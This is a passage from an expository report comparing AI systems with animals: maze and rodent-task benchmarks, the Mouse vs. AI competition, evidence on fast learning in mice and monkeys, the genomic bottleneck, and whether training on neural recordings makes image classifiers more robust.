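More than 60 teams entered a competition on these tests in 2019, without seeing the tests beforehand. The winning program had trained for 70 million steps. The programs were compared with children rather than animals. The 59 children, aged 6 to 10, each played 40 of the tasks. The two best programs beat the children at fetching food and roughly equalled them at choosing between rewards, but the children did significantly better overall. The levels on object permanence, numerosity and causal reasoning were hard for both the children and the programs.

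Voudouris and colleagues later trained two standard reinforcement-learning programs for 25 million steps each. Dreamer-v3, which learns a model of its surroundings, would have come 25th of 64 in the 2019 competition, and a program following a few handwritten rules would have come 27th. The other learner, PPO, would have come 61st, one place behind a program that moved at random.

In a separate experiment, the agent had to press a button to release food, as a rat presses a lever. PPO never learned this in two million steps when it started from random positions. When the researchers first placed it in front of the button and then moved its starting point further away in stages, it managed some versions of the task, but overall it still did no better than chance. Dreamer-v3 also learned from random positions, but did better with the stages. Animal trainers call this method shaping. The experiment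 supports the idea that a well-chosen order of lessons helps a learner. But the lessons were all steps towards one skill, so the experiment is no evidence that learning to get food prepares a program for mathematics.

Mecattaf and colleagues put language models into the same arena in 2024. At each turn, the model received a picture of what was in front of it and replied with simple commands, such as to go forward 10 units or turn 90 degrees. It could also write down its thoughts. It received no new picture until it had finished the commands. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro could complete tasks of this type without special training, but the children beat them on the same 40 tasks. The result was a reasonable summary of 2024, but all three models are now several generations old, so it is a poor guide to how a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

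### Rodent experiments as text

Language models have matched the usual scores of rats and mice on some classic experiments, at least when the experiments are presented as text. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, April 2026) turns nine rodent experiments into small text grids in which the model can step forward, turn or stay still. The instructions are the same for all nine tasks and don't mention the goal, so the model has to discover it from rewards and penalties, as a rat does in an unfamiliar box.

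Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 86.7% of trials on average, against about 78.9% for rodents and 38% for a program that acted at random. Two models, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, tied at 82.2%. The progress is clearest in the radial arm maze, which has eight corridors, four of them with food. The animal has to collect all the food without entering any corridor twice. Rodents managed this about 70% of the time. The best of six smaller, freely downloadable models managed it 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 did it every time.

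The leading models, however, did surprisingly badly in the shuttle box. In this test, a signal warns the animal that a shock is coming, and the animal can escape by crossing into the other half of the box. Rats learn to do so on about 70% of trials. Most of the leading models did so on 10% to 40%, although a very simple reinforcement-learning program scored 100%. Bugaud suspects that the leading models are too cautious about acting early, when the rewards are still hard to interpret.

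These comparisons are rough:

- Bugaud estimated the rodents' success rates from published learning curves, which came from different procedures. The 70% for the shuttle box comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill, and rats that hadn't exercised managed about 53%.
- The models' scores use whichever of three views of each maze suited the model best. With a single view, scores fall by about 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 at roughly the rodents' level.
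- In the water maze, a rat has to remember where a hidden platform is, but in the text version a symbol marks the platform's position.
- One smaller model's score ranged from 20% to 57% depending on settings such as how many moves it made at a time.

The results suggest that leading models can work out an unstated goal from rewards and remember where they have been. The tests don't measure swimming, sniffing or balancing, because the text versions leave those out.

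A different maze experiment shows how much the set-up matters. Guimarães, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Mice Navigate Mazes Alike. Can AI Beat Them?*, built a virtual copy of a branching maze that mice had explored in the dark, and let people see only a short way ahead. In an hour, people collected about 16 rewards on average inside the maze, compared with about 19 for the mice. Both species were quicker to get home than to find the reward, even on their first successful trip.

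Then the researchers gave a reinforcement-learning program and OpenAI's o1-mini only what was immediately around them, and neither found any rewards. Once the agent's coordinates and direction were added, the reinforcement-learning program learned the best route in 100,000 steps, which took a minute on one graphics processor. The language model found a few rewards in 600 steps, which took about seven hours and cost $15. o1-mini dates from 2024, and current models would probably do better, judging by the results on text mazes. But the programs were given their position, while the mice had to work it out from their own movements.

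### Mouse vs. AI

Mouse vs. AI comes closest to a direct contest between an animal and a machine, because both do the same task in the same virtual world. Schneider, Canzano and colleagues set it up as a competition for the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in AI (*Mouse vs. AI*, 2025). The competition opened in July 2025 and closed to entries in November (*Robust Visual Foraging Challenge @ NeurIPS 2025*, 2025).

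The mouse stands on a floating ball with its head fixed, facing three screens that show grass, shrubs and trees moving in the wind. It has five seconds to run to a grey object that is about as bright as its surroundings and lies up to 30 degrees to the left or right. It gets a drop of water if it reaches the object. The mice needed about 13 sessions to become experts, defined as reaching the object in at least 70% of trials at the full distance. The AI agents see the same scene as a greyscale image of 86 by 155 pixels.

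The contest tested how well agents cope when conditions change. Entrants could train their agents in clear weather and in fog. The organisers then tested them in both and in three undisclosed visual disturbances. Half of an agent's score was its average success rate across the conditions, and the other half was its success rate in the worst one, so an agent that failed badly in a single condition couldn't win. In the organisers' first tests, mice kept up a high success rate under difficult conditions, while the organisers' basic agents often failed. Zador and colleagues had described the same pattern with Breakout.

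A student team in Ho Chi Minh City largely removed the weakness. *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team's winning agent succeeded 96.8% of the time on average and 94% in its worst condition, for a score of 95.4%. Its visual system had only two layers. A network with 24 layers did fairly well on average but fell to 51% in its worst condition, so it scored 66%. The team's most useful addition was to rescale each image by the average and spread of brightness in the images seen so far, which raised the score from 91.8% to 95.4%. Training another network on images with added rain, night effects and random masking made it much worse.

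The agent's success rate can't be compared directly with a mouse's, because a mouse stops trying once it is no longer thirsty. Still, mice were expected to have an advantage on this task, and a small team eliminated most of it with a simple network and standard image processing. The task also covers only a small part of what a mouse does, since the agent has to find one object in one artificial meadow, without coordinating legs or facing threats.

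The competition also tested whether an agent that learns the task comes to resemble a mouse inside. The organisers played the mice's view of the scene to each finished agent and measured how well its internal activity predicted the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in the mice's visual cortex. The score is a correlation, so 1 would be perfect. The same team won with a much larger network, which scored 0.152. Their small network, with less than a tenth as many connections, scored 0.145. Pham and colleagues conclude that matching a brain takes a bigger network, but a difference of 0.007 is only slight support. In this contest, a design that excelled at the mouse's task was about as mouse-like inside as one that did not.

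### General intelligence

Whether an AI system is generally intelligent depends partly on which tasks count. If they include tidying an unfamiliar kitchen, a system that can't do that isn't generally intelligent, even if it can prove theorems. That definition makes physical skill necessary, but a system could just as well acquire it after all its other abilities.

*NeuroAI and Beyond*, which argues that general intelligence needs a body, is compatible with this. It proposes putting neural networks, including ones based on language models, into real or simulated bodies so that they can learn how their surroundings behave. Starting with a language model and adding a body later reverses the worm-to-primate sequence that Zador and colleagues recommend. A useful test would compare a robot built on a language model with one whose controller had first mastered a series of simulated animals, on household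 tasks new to both. If the robot with the animal training needed much less practice, or kept improving after the other stalled, the animal-first view would have its first strong evidence.

The best remaining argument for requiring animal-level ability first is that an AI system can have advanced abilities and still lack basic ones. A person who can do mathematics can almost always learn to step away from a signalled shock, because human abilities developed on top of animal ones, but AI developers have no such guarantee. Several models that beat the rodents' average in Bugaud's tests did worse than rats in the shuttle box. In 8% of the wrong answers in the Google exam, a model gave the original answer to a familiar puzzle that had been changed, or accepted a false premise. General intelligence includes coping with new tasks, and people who rely on a system with gaps like these can't easily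 predict where it will fail.

Developers can look for gaps in a model's animal-level abilities without building an artificial rat. They could run each new model through the 900 Animal-AI tests and through rodent experiments in simulated bodies, and treat the animals' scores as a minimum. The tests would have to be harder to pass by reading symbols than Bugaud's water maze, where a program can succeed every time by finding the platform's symbol and walking to it.

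## Why animals learn from few examples

Zador and colleagues hope animals can show AI researchers how to draw general conclusions from a few observations. What engineers could copy depends on why animals can do this. A mouse may learn quickly because it has a better way of learning than a machine, or because it has inherited so much that it has little left to learn.

### Mice in a labyrinth

Some of the best evidence of fast learning comes from Markus Meister's laboratory at the California Institute of Technology. In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) connected an ordinary cage to a dark maze by a short tunnel. The entrance corridor leads to a T-junction, and each arm leads to another T-junction. This branching continues for six levels, with 63 junctions in total, and finishes in 64 dead ends. One dead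 end has a port that releases a drop of water when a mouse pokes it, then stays dry for 90 seconds. Twenty mice each had access to the maze for one night, without any training. Ten were thirsty, and the other ten had water in the cage.

All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 34 minutes. At first, a trip there from the entrance could take hundreds of moves between junctions. After about ten rewards, the mice were often taking the shortest route, which requires six correct choices in a row between left, right and back. A mouse choosing at random would have a 1 in 729 chance of doing that. Late in the night about three-quarters of the trips were perfect, and the fastest took two seconds. To check whether the mice were following their own scent, the researchers rotated the maze 180 degrees for four of them. Three still went to the right port first, and the fourth tried the opposite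 spot once before finding it.

At least five of the ten thirsty mice improved suddenly. After 34 minutes in the maze, one mouse abruptly began taking long, direct routes to the water from distant corridors five times as often as before.

Mice must learn the route to the water port, because no gene could specify where a laboratory will put it, but the way they search for it seems inherited. They prefer going forward to turning back, tend to alternate left and right turns, and favour a side branch over a straight corridor. These habits varied by only about 3% from mouse to mouse and were the same in thirsty mice as in the others. A simulated walker that followed only these habits searched the maze about 87% as efficiently as real mice, compared with 60% for one that turned at random.

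Mice escaping from danger also combine innate preferences with learning. According to *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice*, mice learn the layout of a new arena by exploring it before anything has threatened them, but they favour the shortest escape route without having to learn that it is better.

Mice also look like faster learners if researchers count only rewards. The port pauses for 90 seconds between rewards, so a mouse needs at least 13 minutes to collect ten. Mice make about 2,000 choices an hour in the maze, so it has probably made several hundred by then. In *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026) tested mice in a three-dimensional labyrinth that can be rearranged. Their modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the mouse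 builds a model of its surroundings. A program that learns only from rewards learns nothing during that period.

Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice that lack a hippocampus and a neocortex, the part of the cerebral cortex that only mammals have. These mice explored less efficiently and so learned later, but they still solved the maze, coped with similar mazes and remembered the task for weeks. Because the mutants grew up without these regions, other parts of their brains may have compensated, as happened in mice that lost their hunger neurons soon after birth. Mice can therefore learn routes quickly without these regions, although ordinary mice may still use them to do so.

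Mice learn some mazes more slowly. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, 14 mice took 3 to 18 days to settle on the best route through a maze with several correct routes and some blocked ones.

### Thousands of trials for a simple choice

The International Brain Laboratory made its brain-wide recordings while mice turned a wheel towards a striped patch. The basic version of this task, in which the patch is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, was hard to teach. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021), 140 of the 206 mice that started training mastered it, after an average of 18.4 days and 10,800 trials. The fastest took 3 days and the slowest 59, and the number of trials ranged from about 1,000 to 43,000. Part of the difficulty was that the mice had to detect very faint patches,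 but even reaching 80% correct on the obvious ones took about 7,400 trials.

Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, compared such tasks by how much information an animal gains per trial. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. An animal that learns which of n actions is right in each of m situations gains m × log₂ n bits. By Meister's count, the labyrinth has one two-way choice and five three-way choices, so a mouse that has learned the route has gained 1 + 5 × log₂ 3 = 8.9 bits. Turning the wheel correctly in both situations is worth 2 bits. For a mouse that is right with probability p, the gain is

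2 × [1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)]

At 85% correct, that is 0.78 bits.

| Task | Bits learned | Rewards or trials | Bits per reward or trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat or mouse learns that a sound means a shock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse learns the labyrinth | 8.9 | 10 | 0.9 |
| Cat learns to escape from a puzzle box | About 8 | 5–20 | 0.4–1.6 |
| Mouse learns to turn the wheel | 0.78 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |
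| Rat learns to tap twice, 0.7 seconds apart | 0.55 | 14,000 | 0.00004 |

Mice learn the labyrinth about 10,000 times as fast as the wheel task, although the wheel task is simpler. Meister warns that each figure could be off by a factor of two, but errors of that size hardly matter for a gap this large.

One explanation is that the wheel task makes no sense to a mouse. In nature, turning something with the paws doesn't make a striped patch slide sideways and water appear. Meister suggests that if an animal considers a rule 1,000 times less likely than an ordinary one, it should demand 1,000 times as much evidence. The evidence does need to be that much stronger, but its strength multiplies from trial to trial. If each trial made the rule twice as likely relative to the alternatives, ten trials would be enough, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. So implausibility explains thousands of trials only if the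 mouse learns very little from each one. Meister suggests this could happen because the mouse also notices accidental patterns, such as an itch that happens to come before water on the same side.

Meister's other explanation concerns synapses, which can respond only to local conditions, such as how active the neurons on either side are and whether a chemical like dopamine is present. In training an artificial network, by contrast, a change to one connection can depend on all the others. Despite this limit, the brain can learn a link from a single experience if each event already has its own neurons. For example, if one neuron fires at a certain junction and another fires for a left turn, strengthening a single synapse connects them. If many events share the same neurons, each new link disturbs the old ones. On this account, evolution has given mice separate neurons for the events that matter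 to them, and they must slowly develop such neurons through experience before they can learn quickly about anything else.

This predicts that mice would learn an artificial task faster if they had already spent weeks with its images, even without rewards. In a 2025 *Nature* study, Lin Zhong, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues found that mice learned a task more quickly after running through virtual corridors with the same images and no rewards. Most of the changes that training caused in the visual cortex also appeared without rewards.

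Many of the largest mouse recordings come from the tasks that the animals learn most slowly, and researchers usually start recording after weeks of training. These recordings are therefore the wrong data for AI researchers seeking the mechanism of fast learning. Meister suggests that neuroscientists put equal effort into studying the complex behaviour that animals learn quickly.

### Monkeys that learned how to learn

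Animals can also get better at learning. The psychologist Harry Harlow reported the classic experiment in 1949, and *Role of Reinforcement in Discrimination Learning Set in Monkeys* (Medin, 1972) reviews it. A rhesus monkey chose between two objects, one of which always had food under it. The monkey had to guess the first time, but could tell from the outcome which object to pick from then on. After a number of trials a new pair replaced the old one, and the monkeys worked through 344 pairs.

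The monkeys chose correctly on the second trial 52% of the time on the first eight problems, hardly better than guessing, and more than 90% of the time on the last 112. By Meister's measure, a single trial taught them about 0.001 bits at the start and 0.5 bits at the end. They learned this quickly only after long training. Harlow gave them 50 trials on each of the first 32 problems, 6 on each of the next 200 and about 9 on each of the rest, or roughly 3,800 in all.

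Harlow described this as forming a "learning set". Medin doubted that it required complex abstraction, and argued that monkeys could do it by carrying over the experience of expecting a reward from one problem to the next. Variety seems to help, since in one experiment monkeys that first had 2,000 trials on just six problems later did about as well as monkeys with no practice. Age matters too. *Performance of infant rhesus monkeys on discrimination learning* (Harlow, Harlow and colleagues, 1960) reports almost no sign of learning sets in the youngest monkeys tested, at 60 days old, and even 360-day-olds did worse than adults. So Harlow's results depended on brain maturation as well as practice.

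*Adaptive Intelligence* (Mathis, 2024) describes mice that visited four reward points in a repeating loop on a grid of nine places. The points moved from one task to the next but always formed a loop of four. The mice improved faster on later tasks than on early ones, and eventually made correct inferences on the first trial of a new task.

Engineers can reproduce this kind of learning without imitating a brain. The recurrent network that Jane Wang and colleagues trained on many related tasks also learned slowly at first and then quickly. Harlow's result is therefore good evidence for training on a wide variety of problems, which AI developers already do on a far larger scale.

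### The genomic bottleneck

Animals inherit some abilities instead of learning them through practice. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and pups raised by foster mothers of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, uses such examples to argue that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning methods. An animal that is competent at birth can survive its first weeks and breed sooner, so natural selection favours inherited skills where the environment stays the same for long enough.

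The genome is far too small to list a mammal's connections one by one. The calculation for a mouse goes like this:

1. The mouse genome has about 2.7 billion base pairs. Each is one of four letters, which takes 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 5.4 billion bits, or about 0.7 gigabytes.
2. A mouse has 71 million neurons. Naming one of them takes log₂ 71,000,000, or about 26 bits.
3. If each neuron has 1,000 synapses, the figure Zador uses for humans, the mouse has 71 billion synapses.
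4. Listing the target of every synapse takes 71 billion × 26, or about 1.85 trillion bits.
5. Dividing by the 5.4 billion bits available gives a ratio of about 340.

The number of synapses is the least certain figure. The MICrONS project found about 2,500 synapses per cell in the piece of cortex it mapped, but more than half of a mouse's neurons are tiny cerebellar cells that receive only a few connections each. A list that ignored the order of each neuron's targets would be about a third shorter. The genome must also encode the rest of the mouse. However these figures are adjusted, the genome is at least a hundred times too small to hold the list.

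| | Worm | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 302 | 71 million | About 100 billion |
| Bits in the genome | 200 million | 5.4 billion | 6 billion |
| Bits needed to list the connections | 90,000 | 1.85 trillion | 3,700 trillion |
| Bits needed per bit available | 0.0005 | 340 | 600,000 |

The laboratory worm's genome has more than enough room to list every connection in its nervous system, and worms of the same inbred strain have nearly identical wiring. A mammal has to inherit rules for growing connections instead. A very short rule can specify many connections. For example, "Connect to your four nearest neighbours" would wire up a grid of any size. The genome can also leave out anything the surroundings reliably supply. *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution* (2022) calls this developmental compression.

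Zador thinks the small genome may be an advantage, because it keeps only patterns general enough to be worth reusing, such as the similar wiring of visual and auditory cortex. He argues that evolution could have made it larger, since the marbled lungfish's genome is more than 40 times the size of ours. The arithmetic shows only that whatever a mouse inherits must fit into rules. It doesn't show how much of the mouse's behaviour is innate, because rules for growing a flexible learner would fit just as well as rules for digging a burrow.

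### Compressing an artificial network

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024), Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues in Zador's group tested whether a small set of rules can produce a network that works without training. They used a large network that does the task and a small one that acts as its genome. Every neuron in the large network has a ten-digit binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. The researchers trained the large network briefly, trained the small one to reproduce its connection strengths, used the small one to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle.

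For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973, a 322-fold compression that is close to the ratio for the mouse. The rebuilt network got 94% of new digits right before any further training, compared with 98% for a network trained in the usual way. At 1,038-fold compression it got 79%. Colour photographs of ten kinds of object were harder. A network compressed 92-fold got 76% right, against 89% after full training and 10% by chance. A program for the video game BeamRider could be shrunk about 3,500-fold with little loss of performance.

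The small, compressed network performs well before any further training because it builds on the training of earlier networks. For the digits, Shuvaev and colleagues repeated their cycle 500 times with 10,000 images each time, for a total of 5 million image presentations. An ordinary network needed only about 1.2 million to reach 98%.

The compressed networks did not learn faster either. They started at a higher level and then followed the same learning curve as networks trained from scratch. Rules learned from handwritten digits did not help with pictures of clothing and slightly slowed learning. Transfer worked better between photographs and images of house numbers, where the small network helped as much as the full set of connections with 92 times fewer parameters. A simulated cheetah with a compressed network also ran normally, whereas cheetahs trained from scratch often slid along on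 their backs or tumbled forward. The compressed version adapted faster when the researchers raised gravity by half.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, applied the idea to a network with loops. The network reads a string of ones and zeros and must determine, for example, whether the last 40 digits contain an odd number of ones. It grows by adding copies of one module as the task gets longer, and a small network generates the connections between modules. With 80 units per module, there would be 243,200 of these connections at a length of 40, and the small network needs far fewer numbers to produce them. Networks built from smaller modules also withstood random damage better when the small network had generated their connections. But Hamidi and colleagues measured efficiency by the number of trained values, which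 doesn't measure how many examples the network needed.

So the genomic bottleneck stores skill compactly. But there is only scattered evidence, mainly from the house-number and cheetah experiments, that it makes a network learn from fewer examples, which is the benefit AI developers would care about most.

### Pretraining and evolution

Language models can now pick up tasks from a few examples. OpenAI's 2020 paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* showed that GPT-3 could often do a new task after seeing some worked examples in its input, with no change to its connections. Before that, it had trained on about 300 billion tokens of text, which would take a person roughly 5,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

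Zador argues that this looks hugely wasteful only because it is being compared with a child's few years of listening. An animal's skill comes from its own experience and from that of its ancestors, which Zador puts at "countless quadrillions of individuals" over hundreds of millions of years. Training an artificial network has to replace both, so Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be as good a name for it as supervised learning. Mathis likewise compares the abilities that animals inherit to those of a pretrained model. Karpathy uses the same idea when he calls pretraining "our crappy evolution". On this view, the fast learning of mice looks similar to that of language models, because both follow a long and resource-intensive preparation.

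The comparison has several weak points:

- Evolution passes on very little. GPT-3 has 175 billion connection strengths, which take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, about 500 times as much as a mouse's genome. The figures bear out Patel's objection to Karpathy.
- The two get different feedback. Natural selection acts on how many offspring an animal leaves, while pretraining corrects the model after every token.
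- Mouse ancestors had no written record to learn from.

Pretraining is closer to evolution, childhood and schooling combined. It is unclear whether developers can leave some of it out, but animals are evidence that a much smaller inheritance is enough for some kinds of fast learning. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* suggests that genome-like compression favours simpler solutions that transfer better. A good test would be to compress a language model through a bottleneck as tight as a genome and see whether it could still learn from examples after losing most of its facts.

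Researchers have also tried training language models on less text. The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, limits entrants to at most 100 million words, about what a child hears in the first decade of life. On the challenge's tests, the winning models in the first round beat some models trained on trillions of words. Their advantage came from network design, and most attempts to order the text from easy to hard, as a child might meet it, helped little. This is weak evidence against the hope that AI would learn better by following evolution's sequence of steps, since ordering text by difficulty is very different from modelling a series of animals.

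In Middlebrooks's 2024 interview *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, Zador recalls insisting to people at Google and DeepMind that a language model would never be any good without experience of the physical world, and says, "Yes, I was wrong". Zador's favourite test was to ask what is wrong with making shoelaces out of uncooked spaghetti, and GPT-4 could explain the problem at length.

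### Keeping what has been learned

Animals have a clearer advantage in retaining what they learn quickly. A language model that picks up a task from examples in its input loses that learning when the conversation ends, unless somebody saves it as notes or trains the model again. Meister's point about events that share neurons explains why further training on new material can damage older abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

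Monkeys can keep learning without losing most of what they already know. Medin describes four monkeys that learned 72 pairs of objects and still chose correctly 90% of the time between one and seven months later. In another experiment, monkeys lost about 15% of what they had learned over 20 days, but they went on learning new pairs without wiping out the old ones. Mice may also carry general knowledge from one task to the next. In *Flexible route planning and rapid structure learning by mice in complex environments*, eight mice learned four mazes in turn. In the first three, the number of trials they completed per session grew with practice. In the fourth it was high from the start, although they still had to learn the new routes.

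Language models make up for some of this by keeping long records in their input, and agents that write notes to themselves can work on a task for days. This is more like consulting a diary than having learned a skill. A mouse that has run the labyrinth for a night can find the water without reviewing what happened, and its synapses take up no more room than before. How brains store new skills quickly without losing old ones is probably the most useful thing AI researchers could still learn from these experiments. Mice are convenient for studying this because they learn a maze within hours and remember it for weeks.

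## Whether neural recordings improve AI models

Engineers can use neural recordings more directly than experiments on animal learning, because recordings can serve as training data. A developer can train a network to recognise objects while also matching how a mouse's or monkey's neurons respond to pictures. Researchers have tried this since the late 2010s, mostly with small image classifiers, and the networks usually became better at recognising noisy or distorted pictures. Nobody has clearly shown the same gains in large models, and no leading AI company has said that it trains its models on animal recordings.

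### How researchers score a network against a brain

Neural predictivity is a measure of how well a network's internal activity predicts the activity of real neurons. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, used a typical procedure to compare more than 600 networks with recordings from macaques and people:

1. They take recordings made while an animal looked at pictures, and run the same pictures through the network.
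2. For each brain area they choose one layer of the network and fit a linear map from its units to each neuron. The predicted response is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b, where z₁, z₂, … are the activities of the units, and the fit sets the weights w₁, w₂, … and the constant b.
3. They use the map to predict the neuron's responses to pictures that they left out of the fit.
4. They calculate the correlation between the predicted and the recorded responses, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.
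5. They divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest value that any model could reach given how much the neuron's responses vary at random.

Gokce and colleagues described each picture with up to 30,000 numbers from the network, but their largest macaque dataset has only 22,248 pictures. With more weights than pictures, countless maps would reproduce the recordings perfectly, including the noise. They therefore penalised large weights. Testing on new pictures shows whether the map has only memorised the old ones.

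The noise ceiling exists because a neuron does not respond the same way each time it is shown the same picture. Suppose half of the variance in its responses comes from differences between the pictures and half is random. A perfect model would predict only the first half, so its correlation with the recordings would be √0.5, or 0.71. A model with a correlation of 0.60 would have a corrected score of 0.60 ÷ 0.71 = 0.85. Averaging the responses over 30 showings of each picture, as with the test pictures in the THINGS macaque recordings, would shrink the random variance to a thirtieth and raise this neuron's ceiling to 0.98.

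A high score is weaker evidence than it seems because the fitting step is so flexible. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* compared nine networks of 8 to 201 layers with scans of the human inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the ventral stream. After training and fitting, all nine predicted the scans well, so the score is little help in identifying which design is closest to the brain.

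Controlling neurons is a stricter test of a model than predicting their activity. The Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used leading models to generate images that should set a neuron's firing to a chosen level, then showed the images to monkeys. The models had seemed to predict brain activity equally well, but they differed in how precisely their images controlled the firing. In the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026), Columbia neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte discusses a related strategy of using pictures on which models disagree, which are more informative than pictures on which they agree.

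### Training image classifiers on mouse and monkey data

In the first well-known experiment with mice, Li, Brendel and colleagues showed 5,100 greyscale photographs to mice whose heads were held still, while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex, where visual signals first reach the cortex (*Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, 2019). IARPA, the agency behind the MICrONS project, helped fund the experiment.

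The mice saw most of the photographs only once, so the responses were noisy. Li and colleagues trained a small network to predict them and used its predictions in place of the recordings. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the mouse's two patterns of activity were. They then trained an 18-layer image classifier to reduce two errors at once:

total error = classification error + α × mismatch in similarity

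The mismatch measures how far the classifier's similarities between photographs are from the mouse's, and α sets its weight. Li and colleagues compared similarities instead of fitting a linear map between the network and the brain because such a map can make up for large differences between the two, which puts less pressure on the network to change.

The classifier sorted small greyscale images into ten kinds, such as cats and trucks. With the strongest random noise added, it got about 50% right, compared with about 20% for the same network trained without mouse data. On clean images, it did slightly worse than that network. Using the raw recordings in place of the predicted responses did not produce the same improvement.

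They also tested adversarial attacks, in which an attacker calculates tiny changes to an image that make a network misclassify it. The table gives the size of the change needed to fool each network on a typical image, on a scale where black and white differ by 1.

| Training | Change needed to fool the network |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0025 |
| With similarities from another image network | 0.0028 |
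| With shuffled mouse similarities | 0.0030 |
| With mouse similarities | 0.0034 |
| On adversarial images (an earlier study) | 0.029 |

Shuffling assigns the mouse's similarities to the wrong pairs of photographs, so they no longer reflect what the mouse saw. The shuffled version still produced more than half of the gain, so much of the benefit on this test had little to do with mouse vision. Training directly on adversarial images worked more than eight times as well as the mouse data, although it protects a network poorly against other types of attack.

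Safarani, Nix and colleagues got a cleaner result in *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (2021). They recorded 458 neurons in the primary visual cortex of two macaques looking at about 24,000 photographs. They trained one network to predict how the neurons respond, then used it to estimate the neurons' responses to the 100,000 pictures in a standard training set. A second network learned to classify those pictures and to reproduce the estimated responses.

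The second network saw no distorted pictures during training. On a test with 14 kinds of distortion at five strengths each, it beat an ordinary network on nine kinds. It improved on noise, blur and digital distortions, but not on simulated weather. Shuffled monkey responses gave no benefit, which is good evidence that the real monkey data helped. The network was often nearly as robust as one whose early layers had trained on the distortions. Developers who know which distortions to expect can therefore train on those instead of using monkey data, but they can't predict every distortion that will appear in camera images.

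Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, aligned the late layers of neural networks with recordings from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of six macaques. The more closely a network matched the recordings, the more its mistakes resembled people's and the harder it was to fool with adversarial changes to images. The benefits carried over to a different style of image, but not to kinds of object missing from the recordings. This limits the method, because a laboratory would have to record responses to every kind of object it wanted a network to handle better.

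Pirlot, Gerum and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* that earlier attempts to use brain data to improve accuracy on ordinary pictures, as distinct from robustness, had brought "very modest gains". They attributed this to the method of comparing network and brain, and reported much larger gains with a new method that used recordings from monkey visual cortex.

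The monkey brain may not be an ideal model for resisting adversarial attacks. Researchers searched for the small changes to a picture that most disturb the firing of individual sites in monkeys' IT cortex. They found the sites about as easy to disturb as the units of networks trained on adversarial images.

### Whether the gains survive in larger models

Li, Safarani and their colleagues used images of 64 by 64 pixels or smaller and network designs from the mid-2010s. Developers have since found that training vision models on far larger and more varied sets of images also makes them more robust. Nobody appears to have shown that adding brain data makes those models more robust still.

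Gokce and colleagues came closest to testing whether neural recordings improve AI models. They continued training networks that could already classify photographs, using a mixture of photographs and brain recordings. They kept the linear maps from network activity to recordings fixed, so only the network could change to fit the recordings. One set of recordings came from macaques and five came from people.

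Training on brain data raised a small vision transformer's average match to the brain from 0.529 to 0.535, but its accuracy on photographs fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The largest gain in brain match was from 0.539 to 0.547 in a larger transformer. Accuracy fell with all six sets of recordings. Convolutional networks gained little or nothing in brain match. Replacing the linear map with a more flexible one shared between subjects raised the average score by 0.011, almost twice the small transformer's gain from training, without changing the networks.

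The results are more encouraging for people who want better models of the brain. Training on one set of recordings usually improved the match to the others, even when one came from electrodes and another from brain scans. The gains showed no sign of levelling off as the researchers added recordings. But the training slightly lowered classification accuracy, so the expensive data would not help a developer who wants a better image classifier. The study measured accuracy on ordinary photographs, so it could have missed a gain in robustness.

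Other evidence gives little reason to expect a large improvement from neural recordings. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared many vision models and found only a weak overall link between how closely a model resembles biological vision and how well it resists adversarial attacks. Some tests, such as whether a model relies on shape or texture, predicted robustness much better.

Researchers have also begun to train language models on recordings of human brain activity, a method called brain-tuning. Mice and monkeys cannot supply such data because they do not understand language. The stated aim of brain-tuning in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) is to understand the brain.

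### Better vision models, worse models of the brain

In the early 2010s, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues found that the better a network recognised objects, the better it predicted the activity of neurons in monkeys' IT cortex, although nobody had trained it on neural recordings. Many neuroscientists hoped that AI companies would produce ever better models of the brain as a by-product.

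That link has weakened. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024), by Gokce and Schrimpf, compared over 600 models trained under controlled conditions. With more training data and larger networks, the models' behaviour kept getting closer to that of people, but their match to the brain levelled off. The 2026 study found the same levelling across macaque electrodes, brain scans and sensors on the human scalp. In its simplest form, the curve the researchers fitted is

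score = E − A × X^(−α)

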